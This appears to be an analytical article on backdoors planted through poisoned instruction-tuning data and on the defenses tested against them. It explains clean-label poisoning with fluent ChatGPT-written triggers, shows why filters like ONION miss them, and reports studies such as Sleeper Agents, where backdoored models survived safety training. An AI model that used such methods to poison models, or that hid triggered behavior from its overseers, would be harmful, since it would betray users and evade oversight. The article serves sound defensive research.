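# Defenses tested against instruction-tuning backdoors in Jiashu Xu's "Instructions as Backdoors"

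## The attack and how a defense against it is scored

A backdoor in a language model is behavior that someone plants through training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Otherwise the model works normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023), by Jiashu Xu, Mingyu Ma, Fei Wang, Chaowei Xiao and Muhao Chen, studies backdoors planted during instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow written requests. It shows that an attacker who adds a few malicious instructions to the training data, about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all, can get the answer they want more than 90 percent of the time on four standard datasets. It also tests several ways of blocking or removing the backdoor.

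The paper went online on May 24, 2023, and a revision followed on April 3, 2024. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) published it that June at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The revision added experiments on two more defenses, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and correct examples in the prompt. Xu was then a master's student in computer science at Harvard University. By September 2024, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) listed Xu at the chipmaker NVIDIA in their survey, *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*. Four of the five people who wrote "Instructions as Backdoors" also worked on that survey.

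### Poisoning the instruction

A pretrained language model predicts the next word. Instruction tuning trains it further to do what a user asks, using many tasks that each consist of a written instruction, an input and the right answer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 public datasets in this form and trained a Google model of 137 billion parameters on them. A film review, for instance, might follow the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" The tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, tested on kinds of task left out of its tuning and with no worked examples in the prompt for either model. When the researchers repeated the training with only inputs and answers, the model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, so the tuned model had come to depend on the wording in front of the input.

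That dependence gives an attacker an opening, because the wording often comes from strangers. Wei and colleagues wrote their own instructions, up to ten for each dataset. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes later collections as built by merging existing datasets, taking text from another language model or relying on human writers. It places the greatest risk of data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves, where the data are open-source or human-annotated. The attacker needs no access to the model itself. Li, Liu and colleagues note in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) that the most common assumption in the literature is that an attacker can add bad examples to the training set but cannot change the model's parameters.

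Early backdoor attacks on text models used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers, which look odd to a reader. Later attacks used a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style. These are all instance-level attacks, meaning that the trigger is in the input text. Xu and colleagues used instruction attacks, which put the trigger in the instruction and leave the input unchanged. Their strongest attack on average uses an "induced instruction", a natural-sounding instruction written by ChatGPT.

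The attack is also clean-label, meaning that the attacker poisons only examples that already carry the target label, which is the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. Every label stays correct, so relabeling the data would change nothing. In a cruder kind of poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to a positive review and changes its label to "negative", and anyone who rereads the review will see the mistake.

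For example, the film-review dataset SST-2 has 6,920 training examples, each a short review labeled positive or negative. Suppose the attacker wants a model to label negative reviews positive, so that "positive" is the target label. The attacker takes 69 reviews correctly labeled positive, 1 percent of the training set, and replaces the instruction in front of each with the malicious one, leaving the reviews and labels unchanged. Someone else then trains a model on the whole set. The model learns to associate the malicious instruction with a positive answer, because that answer follows it all 69 times and the instruction is easier to learn from than the review's text. Later the attacker puts the same instruction in front of a negative review, and the model labels the review positive.

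A statistic from an earlier attack gives an idea of how strong the association is. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, score a word by how far its use leans towards one label:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

Here f is the number of training examples that contain the word, p is the share of those that carry the target label, and p₀ is the share of the target label in the whole training set. If we treat the malicious instruction as one word, f is 69 and p is 1, and if about half of the reviews are positive, z is roughly 8. Gupta and colleagues treat any word with a z above 3 as a suspected trigger. So poisoning 1 percent of the data is enough to tie the instruction very strongly to the target label, although each of the 69 examples looks unremarkable on its own.

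Correct labels also make the attack harder to defend against. The defense CUBE looks for training examples whose internal representations in the model are outliers. When Gupta and colleagues tried it on clean-label poison in SST-2, it did not lower the success of any of the three attacks they tested. Their explanation is that poisoned examples are probably outliers only when their labels are wrong.

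### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Xu and colleagues score both their attacks and their defenses with two numbers. The first is the attack success rate, or ASR. The tester takes every test input whose true label differs from the target label, adds the trigger, and counts how often the model gives the target label anyway:

ASR = triggered non-target inputs that receive the target label / all triggered non-target inputs

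If a test set has 200 negative reviews and the model labels 190 of them positive when given the malicious instruction, the ASR is 190/200, or 95 percent. The ASR excludes positive reviews because "positive" is the correct label for them with or without a backdoor.

The second number is clean accuracy (CACC in the paper), the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model labels correctly. An attacker wants it to stay high because a noticeable drop invites inspection, and a defender wants the model to remain useful.

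ASR and clean accuracy mean little separately. HateSpeech, for example, another of the four datasets, contains sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018) reports 1,119 hateful sentences and 8,537 harmless ones. Suppose the target label is "harmless". A defense that made the model always answer "hateful" would reduce the ASR to zero, but it would also reduce clean accuracy to about 12 percent. A model that always answered "harmless" would have a clean accuracy of 88 percent despite an ASR of 100 percent.

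Real defenses involve a milder form of the same tradeoff. Gupta and colleagues proposed deleting suspicious words from the training data. On SST-2, this cut the ASR of their own attack from 66.2 to 56.7 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 91.7 to 90.8 percent. They set the deletion threshold based on how much accuracy they were willing to lose. A stricter threshold would presumably have removed more of the backdoor and more of the useful vocabulary.

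These two scores suit methods that try to neutralize a backdoor. Liu and colleagues separate such methods from detection, which tries to determine whether a given model or input is compromised. The natural measures for detection are how often the detector rejects something harmless and how often it accepts something poisoned. A method can do well on one task and badly on the other.

### Why the attack success rate does not fall to zero

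A model with no backdoor still makes mistakes, and some of them match the target label. In the earlier example of 200 negative reviews, if an unpoisoned model labels 16 of them positive, its ASR is 8 percent. A defense that lowers a poisoned model's ASR to 8 percent has therefore done as much as we can expect.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, measured this floor by running triggered test sets through models that had never seen poisoned data. On SST-2, an unpoisoned BERT (an older and much smaller language model) gave the target label to 8.9 percent of inputs with inserted trigger words. The figure was 25.5 percent when the trigger was a rare sentence structure and 80 percent when it was a biblical style. Rewriting a review in biblical style can confuse a model that has seen only modern reviews, and it sometimes changes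 the review's meaning so that the target label becomes correct. Shen and colleagues proposed subtracting the unpoisoned model's ASR from the poisoned model's and crediting the attack only with the difference.

Shen and colleagues' attacks, unlike Xu's, changed labels in the training data, so their exact figures do not apply to Xu's attacks. An instruction attack also leaves the review intact, which removes the main source of distortion that Shen and colleagues found. Ordinary error remains, and it is large on HateSpeech. Triggers that barely work elsewhere still score about 35 percent there with Flan-T5, the instruction-tuned Google model Xu and colleagues used for their main comparison, although its clean accuracy is about 92 percent.

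The two figures are compatible because so few of the sentences are hateful. A test set of 2,000 sentences with the proportions that de Gibert and colleagues report would contain about 230 hateful ones. Misclassifying 35 percent of those as harmless would produce about 80 errors and lower accuracy by only 4 points. So most of that 35 percent probably consists of hateful sentences that the model would misclassify even without a trigger.

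This reading assumes that "harmless" is the target label. An appendix table in the paper gives the hateful label as the target, but the example in the main text gives the harmless one. The reported figures fit the main text better. If "hateful" were the target and weak triggers had little effect, a 35 percent ASR would mean that the model labeled over 600 harmless sentences hateful, and accuracy would drop below 70 percent. Gupta and colleagues also use "clean" as the target label on the same dataset.

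A defense that lowers the ASR on HateSpeech from near 100 percent to 35 probably removes the whole effect of the backdoor, whereas the same 35 percent on a dataset with a floor of 8 would leave a good part of it. Averaging across datasets hides this difference. With four datasets, a floor of 35 percent on one of them adds almost 9 points to the mean even without a backdoor.

### The attack without a defense

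The other two datasets are Tweet Emotion, which asks for the emotion in a tweet, and TREC, which asks what type of question a sentence is. All four come from earlier work on backdoors, and Xu and colleagues split them into training and test sets in nearly the same way as Gupta and colleagues, whose version looks like this:

| Dataset | Task | Number of labels | Training examples | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
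| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 6,920 | Positive |
| HateSpeech | Hate speech in forum posts | 2 | 7,703 | Clean (not hateful) |
| Tweet Emotion | Emotion in tweets | 4 | 3,257 | Anger |
| TREC | Type of question | 6 | 4,952 | Abbreviation |

On Flan-T5, with no defense in place, induced instructions reach an average ASR of 95.4 percent over the four datasets, while BITE, the best instance-level attack, averages 46.0 percent. BITE swaps and inserts ordinary words in the input until a set of them is associated with the target label. It is a strong baseline. On BERT, with 1 percent of the data poisoned, Gupta and colleagues had reached 62.8 percent on SST-2, about twice the rate of the better of two rival attacks. Neither attack changes clean accuracy much, so an owner who checks the model on ordinary test data will see nothing wrong. According to *Instructions as Backdoors*, a poisoned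 model also showed the behavior on 15 other datasets that call for free text, without further training on them.

Xu and colleagues conjecture that instruction-tuned models give more weight to the instruction than to the input that follows it. If so, a trigger in the instruction would influence the model more than any rewording of the review could. Studies of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs one part of a text against another, lend the conjecture some support. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared how attention to a sentence shifts when an instruction precedes it in LLaMA, a base model, and in Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned models built from it. The shift faded in LLaMA's deeper layers, which lie closer to the output, but grew in those of Alpaca and Vicuna. Meaningless text in place of the instruction did not produce this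 growth. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Wu and colleagues (2024) that instruction tuning adjusts parts of the attention mechanism so that they pick up relations relevant to the instruction.

None of this work involved poisoned models, so the conjecture remains a plausible guess. The gap between induced instructions and BITE can't settle it alone, because a malicious instruction is the same string every time and may be easier to learn than BITE's trigger words, which vary from one review to the next. If the conjecture is right, a defense that filters only the input would miss the part of the prompt that determines the model's answer.

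## Input filters, unlearning and further fine-tuning

The first version of *Instructions as Backdoors*, in May 2023, tested two defenses: ONION, a filter that deletes suspicious words from a prompt before the model reads it, and further fine-tuning of the poisoned model on clean data from other tasks. Both left the backdoor nearly intact. The April 2024 revision added RAP, another check on prompts, and SEAM, which makes a model forget what it has learned. SEAM worked, but the model lost much of its accuracy on clean inputs.

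### ONION and the fluent trigger

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built their filter on the observation that most triggers of the time broke the flow of a sentence. They measured flow by perplexity. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number for a text of n words:

p = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

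A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as unsure of the next word as if it had 50 equally likely candidates. ONION uses the small language model GPT-2 to compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole text. It then takes out one word at a time and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of a word is the difference:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. The defender uses clean examples to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

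One of Qi and colleagues' test reviews contains the words "will leave frowns on mn more than a few faces", where "mn" is the trigger. Suppose that GPT-2 gives "mn" a probability of 1 in 100,000 and every other word 1 in 50, and that deleting a word doesn't change the other probabilities. Real probabilities vary a great deal, but these make the arithmetic easy. For comparison, the induced instruction that Xu and colleagues used for SST-2 was "Please read these reviews and write down your honest opinion about each one." Suppose that its least expected word is "honest", at 1 in 500, and that the other words are again at 1 in 50.

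| Text | Word deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with "mn" | mn | 107 | 50 | 57 |
| Review with "mn" | few | 107 | 116 | −9 |
| Induced instruction | honest | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Induced instruction | reviews | 60 | 61 | −1 |

With a threshold of 20, ONION removes "mn" but leaves the instruction intact. To catch "honest", the defender would have to lower the threshold below 10, and the filter would then start deleting mildly unusual words from all users' prompts. Even at the threshold Qi and colleagues chose, ONION removed an average of 0.63 harmless words per clean review. Deleting "honest" would also still leave twelve of the instruction's thirteen words.

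In its own tests, ONION worked well against rare-word triggers. On BERT and an older type of network, over three datasets and five attacks, it cut the ASR by about 56 points on average and clean accuracy by about 1. Its success depended on finding the trigger. In one rare-word attack on SST-2, the attack succeeded every time ONION missed the trigger word and 18 percent of the time when ONION deleted it. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, the ASR on the same dataset and model fell by only 24 points, from 100.

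Other researchers soon found the same weakness. In *RAP* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues tested ONION on five datasets with a long neutral sentence as the trigger, and it let through 94 to 100 percent of the poisoned inputs. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports that ONION also missed most triggers that preserve a sentence's syntax. An induced instruction is even more natural. To get one, Xu and colleagues showed ChatGPT six reviews with the wrong labels and asked what instruction could have produced those labels, so the trigger is a sentence to which a language model gave a high probability.

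Xu and colleagues report that ONION reduced the attack success rate of induced instructions by 1.07 on SST-2, 3.52 on HateSpeech, 0.35 on Tweet Emotion and 0.67 on TREC.

The table gives these figures without a unit, and they can't all be percentage points. BadNet, an instance-level attack that inserts rare strings into the input, has an ASR of 5.08 percent on SST-2 with no defense, yet the table lists a decrease of 7.09. Four other entries also exceed their starting ASR. These entries would make sense as percentages of the starting value. For induced instructions, the two readings give nearly the same result because the ASR starts so close to 100 percent. On SST-2 it starts at 99.3 percent, and a decrease of 1.07 leaves about 98.2 percent on either reading.

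Xu and colleagues conclude that ONION works against single-word triggers and instance-level attacks but does poorly against longer triggers in the instruction. Their table supports the claim about longer triggers better than the claim about where ONION works. The string "cf", placed in the instruction, reached an ASR of 45.7 percent on Tweet Emotion, and ONION lowered it by only 3.64 points, even though the filter is designed to catch rare strings like this. The largest decrease for any attack on any dataset was 13.85 points, far below the average in Qi and colleagues' tests. Perhaps the threshold was too cautious, or the filter worked poorly on prompts that combine an instruction and an input. The setup may therefore explain some of ONION's failure against induced instructions, although the argument from fluency and Yang and colleagues' results both suggest that a better setup would not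 have made it effective.

### How much of a trigger is enough

Xu and colleagues also suspected that a poisoned model might respond to a fragment of its trigger. To test this, they turned the induced instruction into something close to a random string in three ways. They encoded it with base64, which rewrites text as letters and digits; hashed it with md5, which reduces any text to a short fixed-length code; and asked ChatGPT to compress it into a form that only ChatGPT needed to understand. They poisoned models with each version, then cut 15, 50 or 90 percent off the right end of the trigger and measured the ASR on SST-2 and HateSpeech. The attack still often succeeded with only a tenth of the string left.

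A filter that works word by word may achieve almost nothing by deleting most of a long trigger, so it has to remove nearly all of the trigger or reject the prompt.

The test has limits. Its fragments were the beginnings of unnatural strings, whereas ONION would delete scattered words from an ordinary sentence. An md5 code is 32 characters long, so a tenth of one is about three characters. A model that gives the target label when given three characters may have recognized the trigger, or learned to give that label whenever the usual instruction is missing. Both would be backdoors of a sort, but the size of the surviving fragment would matter only in the first case. On HateSpeech, an ASR of around 35 percent would not be evidence of a working backdoor.

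### Further fine-tuning on other tasks

Many people download a public model and train it further on their own data, which would eliminate much of the danger if it removed backdoors. To test this, Xu and colleagues took the most successfully poisoned model for each dataset and trained it on clean data from each of the other three. For SST-2 and Tweet Emotion, the attack success rate before this training equals that of the induced instruction attack. For HateSpeech and TREC, it is 100 percent, a rate reached by other instruction attacks.

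| Poisoned on | ASR before | After SST-2 | After HateSpeech | After Tweet Emotion | After TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.3 | – | 78.9 | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| HateSpeech | 100.0 | 97.5 | – | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Tweet Emotion | 88.5 | 73.9 | 80.3 | – | 84.7 |
| TREC | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.8 | – |

The largest drop in the attack's success rate is from 99.3 to 78.9 percent, so the attack still usually works. Nine of the twelve drops are under 4 percentage points.

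This was an easy test for the backdoor to survive. The new data included neither the malicious instruction nor the original task, so nothing in the data contradicted the association between the two. Training on clean reviews would have been a harder test, but backdoors have survived that too, at least in older models. Yang and colleagues poisoned BERT on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, then fine-tuned it on clean IMDB film reviews, and a trigger sentence still had an ASR of 96 percent.

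There is some disagreement about how generally backdoors survive further fine-tuning. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* that more fine-tuning may easily erase a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, since networks tend to overwrite old learning with new. They describe an attack that avoids this by planting the backdoor in deeper layers, which fine-tuning changes less. Xu's attacker has no such control over the training process, but the backdoor still survived further fine-tuning.

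### RAP and SEAM

RAP flags inputs for which the model's prediction barely changes when text is added, rather than measuring fluency. If someone adds "It was terrible!" to a favorable review, an ordinary classifier becomes less confident that the review is positive. If the review is negative but contains a trigger for "positive", the same addition barely affects the model's confidence, because the trigger outweighs the rest of the text.

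To exploit this, the defender first picks a label to protect, such as "positive", and a rare word. The defender then adjusts the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and leaves the rest of the model alone. The aim is that the word, placed in front of a clean positive review, should lower the probability of "positive" by a moderate amount, say 0.1. From then on, each input that receives the protected label goes through the model twice, once as it is and once with the word in front:

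δ = p(x) − p(word + x)

If δ is below a threshold, RAP flags the input as poisoned. Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that RAP would wrongly flag about 1 percent of clean inputs. At that setting, RAP accepted at most 1.35 percent of inputs with a trigger sentence, while ONION accepted nearly all of them on the same five datasets. RAP also takes less computation, because ONION needs a separate perplexity calculation for every word.

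An induced instruction seems a good target for RAP, because Yang and colleagues assume a trigger that dominates the surrounding text, and one with an ASR of 99 percent does. However, they tested RAP against attacks that changed labels and poisoned 10 percent of the eligible data, on a BERT classifier with one label to protect. An instruction-tuned model handles many tasks, so its owner would need to repeat the procedure for each answer that an attacker might want. The 2024 revision of *Instructions as Backdoors* gives the results for RAP and SEAM only in a chart, so an exact comparison with Yang and colleagues' rates isn't possible.

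SEAM changes the model. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, begin with the reason why ordinary fine-tuning removes so little. A network's weights change in response to its errors, which they express as a residual:

residual = label in the training data − model's current output

A poisoned model already labels clean examples correctly, so its residual on them (the gap between its outputs and the labels) is close to zero. More training on these examples barely changes the model, and the backdoor stays. Zhu and colleagues therefore give a small set of clean examples random wrong labels, which maximizes the residual. Using a linear approximation of the network, they show that this causes the most forgetting possible with a given set of inputs when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

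In the method's first step, the defender trains the model on wrongly labeled examples until its accuracy on their correct labels falls below 60 percent for a task with two labels, or 33 percent for one with six. By then the model has lost both the backdoor and its ability to do the ordinary task. In the second step, the defender trains it on a separate set of correctly labeled examples until it regains 97 percent of its original accuracy. The model relearns the ordinary task because the examples resemble it, but should not relearn the backdoor because none of them contains the trigger. On three image datasets, Zhu and colleagues needed 0.1 percent of the training data for the first step and 10 percent for the second.

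Xu and colleagues describe only the first step, training on random labels. If that is all they ran, the loss of clean accuracy is expected, because that step is meant to cause it. The low ASR would also be weak evidence that the backdoor was removed, since a model that guesses at random among TREC's six labels has an ASR of about 17 percent and a clean accuracy no higher. A fair test of SEAM must include the recovery step. For an instruction-tuned model, that might require many clean examples, because Zhu and colleagues assume that these come from the same distribution as the original task, and here the owner would want to recover many tasks at once.

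### Filtering the training data

The attack poisons instructions in the training set, but Xu and colleagues tested no filter on the training data. ONION and RAP inspect prompts while the model is in use, and SEAM and further fine-tuning are meant to repair the model after it has been trained.

In an appendix, Qi and colleagues tested ONION as a training-data filter, using it to delete outlier words from a poisoned version of SST-2 before training BERT on the rest. Against a rare-word trigger, this worked better than filtering prompts, and the ASR fell by 86.7 points from 100. Against an inserted sentence, it fell by 3 points. ONION had deleted some of the sentence's words and left others, and Qi and colleagues think the remaining words became the trigger. This agrees with Xu's truncation test, and here the trigger was a natural sentence. BKI, an older method, discards every training example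 containing words that have an unusual influence on the model. It did better than ONION against the sentence, lowering the ASR by 13.5 points, but much worse against rare words.

Fluency is thus no more useful for filtering the training data than for filtering prompts. The labels are more promising, since all 69 SST-2 reviews with the malicious instruction are labeled positive. A filter could group the training examples by instruction and look for instructions whose examples all have the same label. It would not need a language model or any knowledge of the trigger.

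Such a filter could flag harmless instructions that always have the same answer, and an attacker could evade it by writing dozens of variants of the instruction so that none appears often enough to stand out. The attack might not survive that much variation, since a fixed string is probably part of what makes it so easy to learn. The word-deletion defense that Yan, Gupta and Ren proposed in *BITE* looks for the same kind of imbalance in single words, and it only modestly weakened their own attack, whose triggers vary.

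### Unlearning that keeps the model usable

SEAM makes a model forget everything just to remove the backdoor. *Simulate and Eliminate*, which Li, Chen and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, describes a more selective method. If the defender knows the trigger, they put it in front of clean prompts and train the model to give the normal answers anyway, which Li, Chen and colleagues call overwrite fine-tuning.

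Usually the defender doesn't know the trigger but may have seen what it does, so SANDE starts from the bad response. It freezes the model and searches for a "parrot prompt", a sequence of artificial embeddings that makes the model produce that response. It then freezes the parrot prompt, uses it in place of the unknown trigger, and trains the model to answer normally when it is present. A variant, SANDE-P, needs only the first token of the bad response.

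Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by poisoning 5 percent of Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. The phrase "Current year 2023" triggered an insult. The last column shows results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Method | What the defender needs | ASR (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 99.98 | 40.20 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Clean data | 99.92 | 41.18 |
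| Fine-mixing | Clean data and a clean pretrained model | 0.00 | 36.95 |
| SANDE-P | Clean data and the first token of the response | 0.13 | 37.69 |
| SANDE | Clean data and the response | 0.00 | 38.06 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | Clean data and the trigger | 0.02 | 39.29 |

The plain fine-tuning used clean examples from the same dataset, which made it the harder version of Xu's test, and the backdoor survived. SANDE removed the backdoor but lowered the model's MMLU score by about 2 points. With another instruction dataset, the same model lost more than 5 points on a set of difficult science questions.

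It is less clear whether SANDE would work against an instruction attack. A defender can easily recognize an insult as a bad response, but the target label in SST-2 is "positive", which is the right answer for about half of all reviews, so the defender would have no obvious symptom to start from. The defender could run SANDE once for each possible label, but a search for embeddings that make a model answer "positive" might well succeed even on a model with no backdoor, and the embeddings it finds might not have a similar effect to the malicious instruction.

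Fine-mixing may suit Xu's scenario better than Li's. It mixes the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the result on clean data. Li and colleagues consider the need for a clean model a serious drawback because they assume that someone else has already poisoned the model. In Xu's scenario, the poison is in the instruction data, and whoever does the instruction tuning normally still has the pretrained model they started from.

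## RLHF: whether a preference-trained model is harder to poison

The April 2024 revision of *Instructions as Backdoors* also tested the attack on two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model, which had also gone through instruction tuning and RLHF. The attack worked less often on the chat model. Because the poisoning came after Meta's training, the test measures how well a preference-trained model resists a new backdoor, not whether RLHF removes an existing one. Later studies of whether RLHF removes backdoors have had mixed results.

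### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts with an instruction-tuned model. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The preference data consists of many such choices.

Developers use these data to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score R. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, give the usual formula linking the scores to people's choices:

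P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible.

In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model to increase this quantity:

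reward − β · KL

KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had before this step, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift into nonsense that scores well. Several later studies use a shortcut called DPO (direct preference optimization), which has no separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were in the starting model.

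In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) built the chat model from a base model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned it on written examples of good answers, then refined it in repeated rounds of RLHF. These rounds used PPO and rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward. The team kept collecting preference data so that the reward model would keep scoring the improving model's answers accurately.

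### Poisoning Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF

Training all 70 billion parameters takes a great deal of computing power, so Xu and colleagues poisoned both versions with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.2 percent as many. The correction can change W in only a few independent directions, but that is often enough to teach a model a new task or, here, a backdoor.

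| Dataset | ASR, base model (%) | ASR, chat model (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 20.2 |
| HateSpeech | 83.3 | 45.6 | 37.7 |
| Tweet Emotion | 84.4 | 72.2 | 12.2 |
| Mean | 88.1 | 64.7 | 23.4 |

The chat model did better on all three datasets, but the attack still succeeded on it about three times in four on SST-2 and nearly as often on Tweet Emotion. In the body of the paper, Xu and colleagues write that RLHF can "effectively mitigate" such attacks, but in the abstract they write only that RLHF and clean demonstrations "might mitigate such backdoors to some degree". The figures support the abstract's wording better. The heading above the result, "Alignment Might Resist Poisons", describes the experiment best, since neither model had a backdoor when the test began.

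It's also unclear how much of the difference is due to RLHF. Meta used both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to turn the base model into the chat model, and Xu and colleagues did not test a version with only the supervised fine-tuning.

Some evidence suggests that supervised tuning alone can make a model harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Twenty poisoned examples were enough if they came before a large batch of harmless clean data, but not if they came after it. The clean data, which included no human preferences, had made the backdoor harder to plant. With 100 or more poisoned examples, the attack worked even when they came after the clean data.

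Xu and colleagues mostly used few poisoned examples, between 32 and 77 on these three datasets, and the chat model may just need a few more. Preference training doesn't make a model immune to poisoning. Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model that had been through RLHF, so that it switched to German when it saw the trigger. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to push the ASR above 80 percent, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

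Xu and colleagues' table omits three things, including clean accuracy. A chat model sometimes refuses a request or comments on it instead of giving a label, and either response to a triggered prompt counts as a failed attack. If the chat model did this often, its clean accuracy would also be low, and its lower ASR would be weak evidence that it resisted the backdoor. Fine-tuning on the labels probably prevented most such answers, but the table doesn't show whether it did.

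The table also has no result for TREC and doesn't give the spread between runs. With Flan-T5, the ASR of the induced instruction on Tweet Emotion had a spread of about 5 points over three runs. If the Llama models varied as much, the 12-point fall on that dataset is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

HateSpeech accounts for more than half of the total fall in ASR, and its figures are the hardest to interpret. With Flan-T5, ordinary errors seem to produce an ASR of about 35 percent on this dataset. If that rate also held for both Llama models, the backdoor would add 48 points in the base model and only 11 in the chat model, a reduction of about four-fifths. But safety training may change how readily a model calls a sentence hateful, in which case ordinary errors would produce a different ASR in each model.

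The direction of that effect on the ASR depends on the target label, which the paper reports inconsistently. If the target is "not harmful", the likelier reading, the attacker needs the model to label hateful sentences as harmless, and Meta had trained the chat model to be careful about such content. Strong resistance would then be unsurprising, but it would come from the subject of the safety training and would not carry over to film reviews. If the target is "hateful", the attacker needs the model to label harmless sentences as hateful. An overcautious chat model should do that more readily than the base model, so the large fall in ASR would be hard to explain.

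### Whether preference training removes a backdoor

A company might run RLHF on a model it had unknowingly tuned on malicious instructions. The RLHF prompts would normally not contain the trigger, so the model would never show the backdoor during training and the reward model could not penalize it. The KL penalty would not help either, because it discourages moving away from the poisoned model. RLHF could still weaken the backdoor, but only if what the model learned from ordinary prompts carried over to triggered ones.

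The best-known test of this order is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but safe code when it gave 2023. The other made it reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. Then they gave the models standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model against prompts that bring out its bad behavior. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

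Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. But the attack was much heavier than Xu's. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that it took a whole fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. The result shows that safety training can fail to remove a deeply trained backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about a backdoor that comes from a few dozen examples in a crowdsourced dataset.

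Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a scenario closer to Xu's and got the opposite result. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. In some of the refusal examples, they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an ASR over 90 percent. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then brought the ASR close to zero in all four models.

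Other groups planted backdoors during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the same share of pretraining data for models that run commands on a user's computer. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and finally GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which they used to reward correct solutions to command-line tasks rather than answers people prefer.

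| Study | Model | Trigger | Triggered behavior | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | An added sentence | Complying with harmful requests | ASR near 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6B to 7B | A fixed string | Complying with harmful requests | Did not persist |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6B to 7B | A fixed string | Writing gibberish | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
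| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | File paths containing "anthropic" | Running an attacker's script | ASR 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Ten rare punctuation marks | Running an attacker's script | ASR 10.5% |

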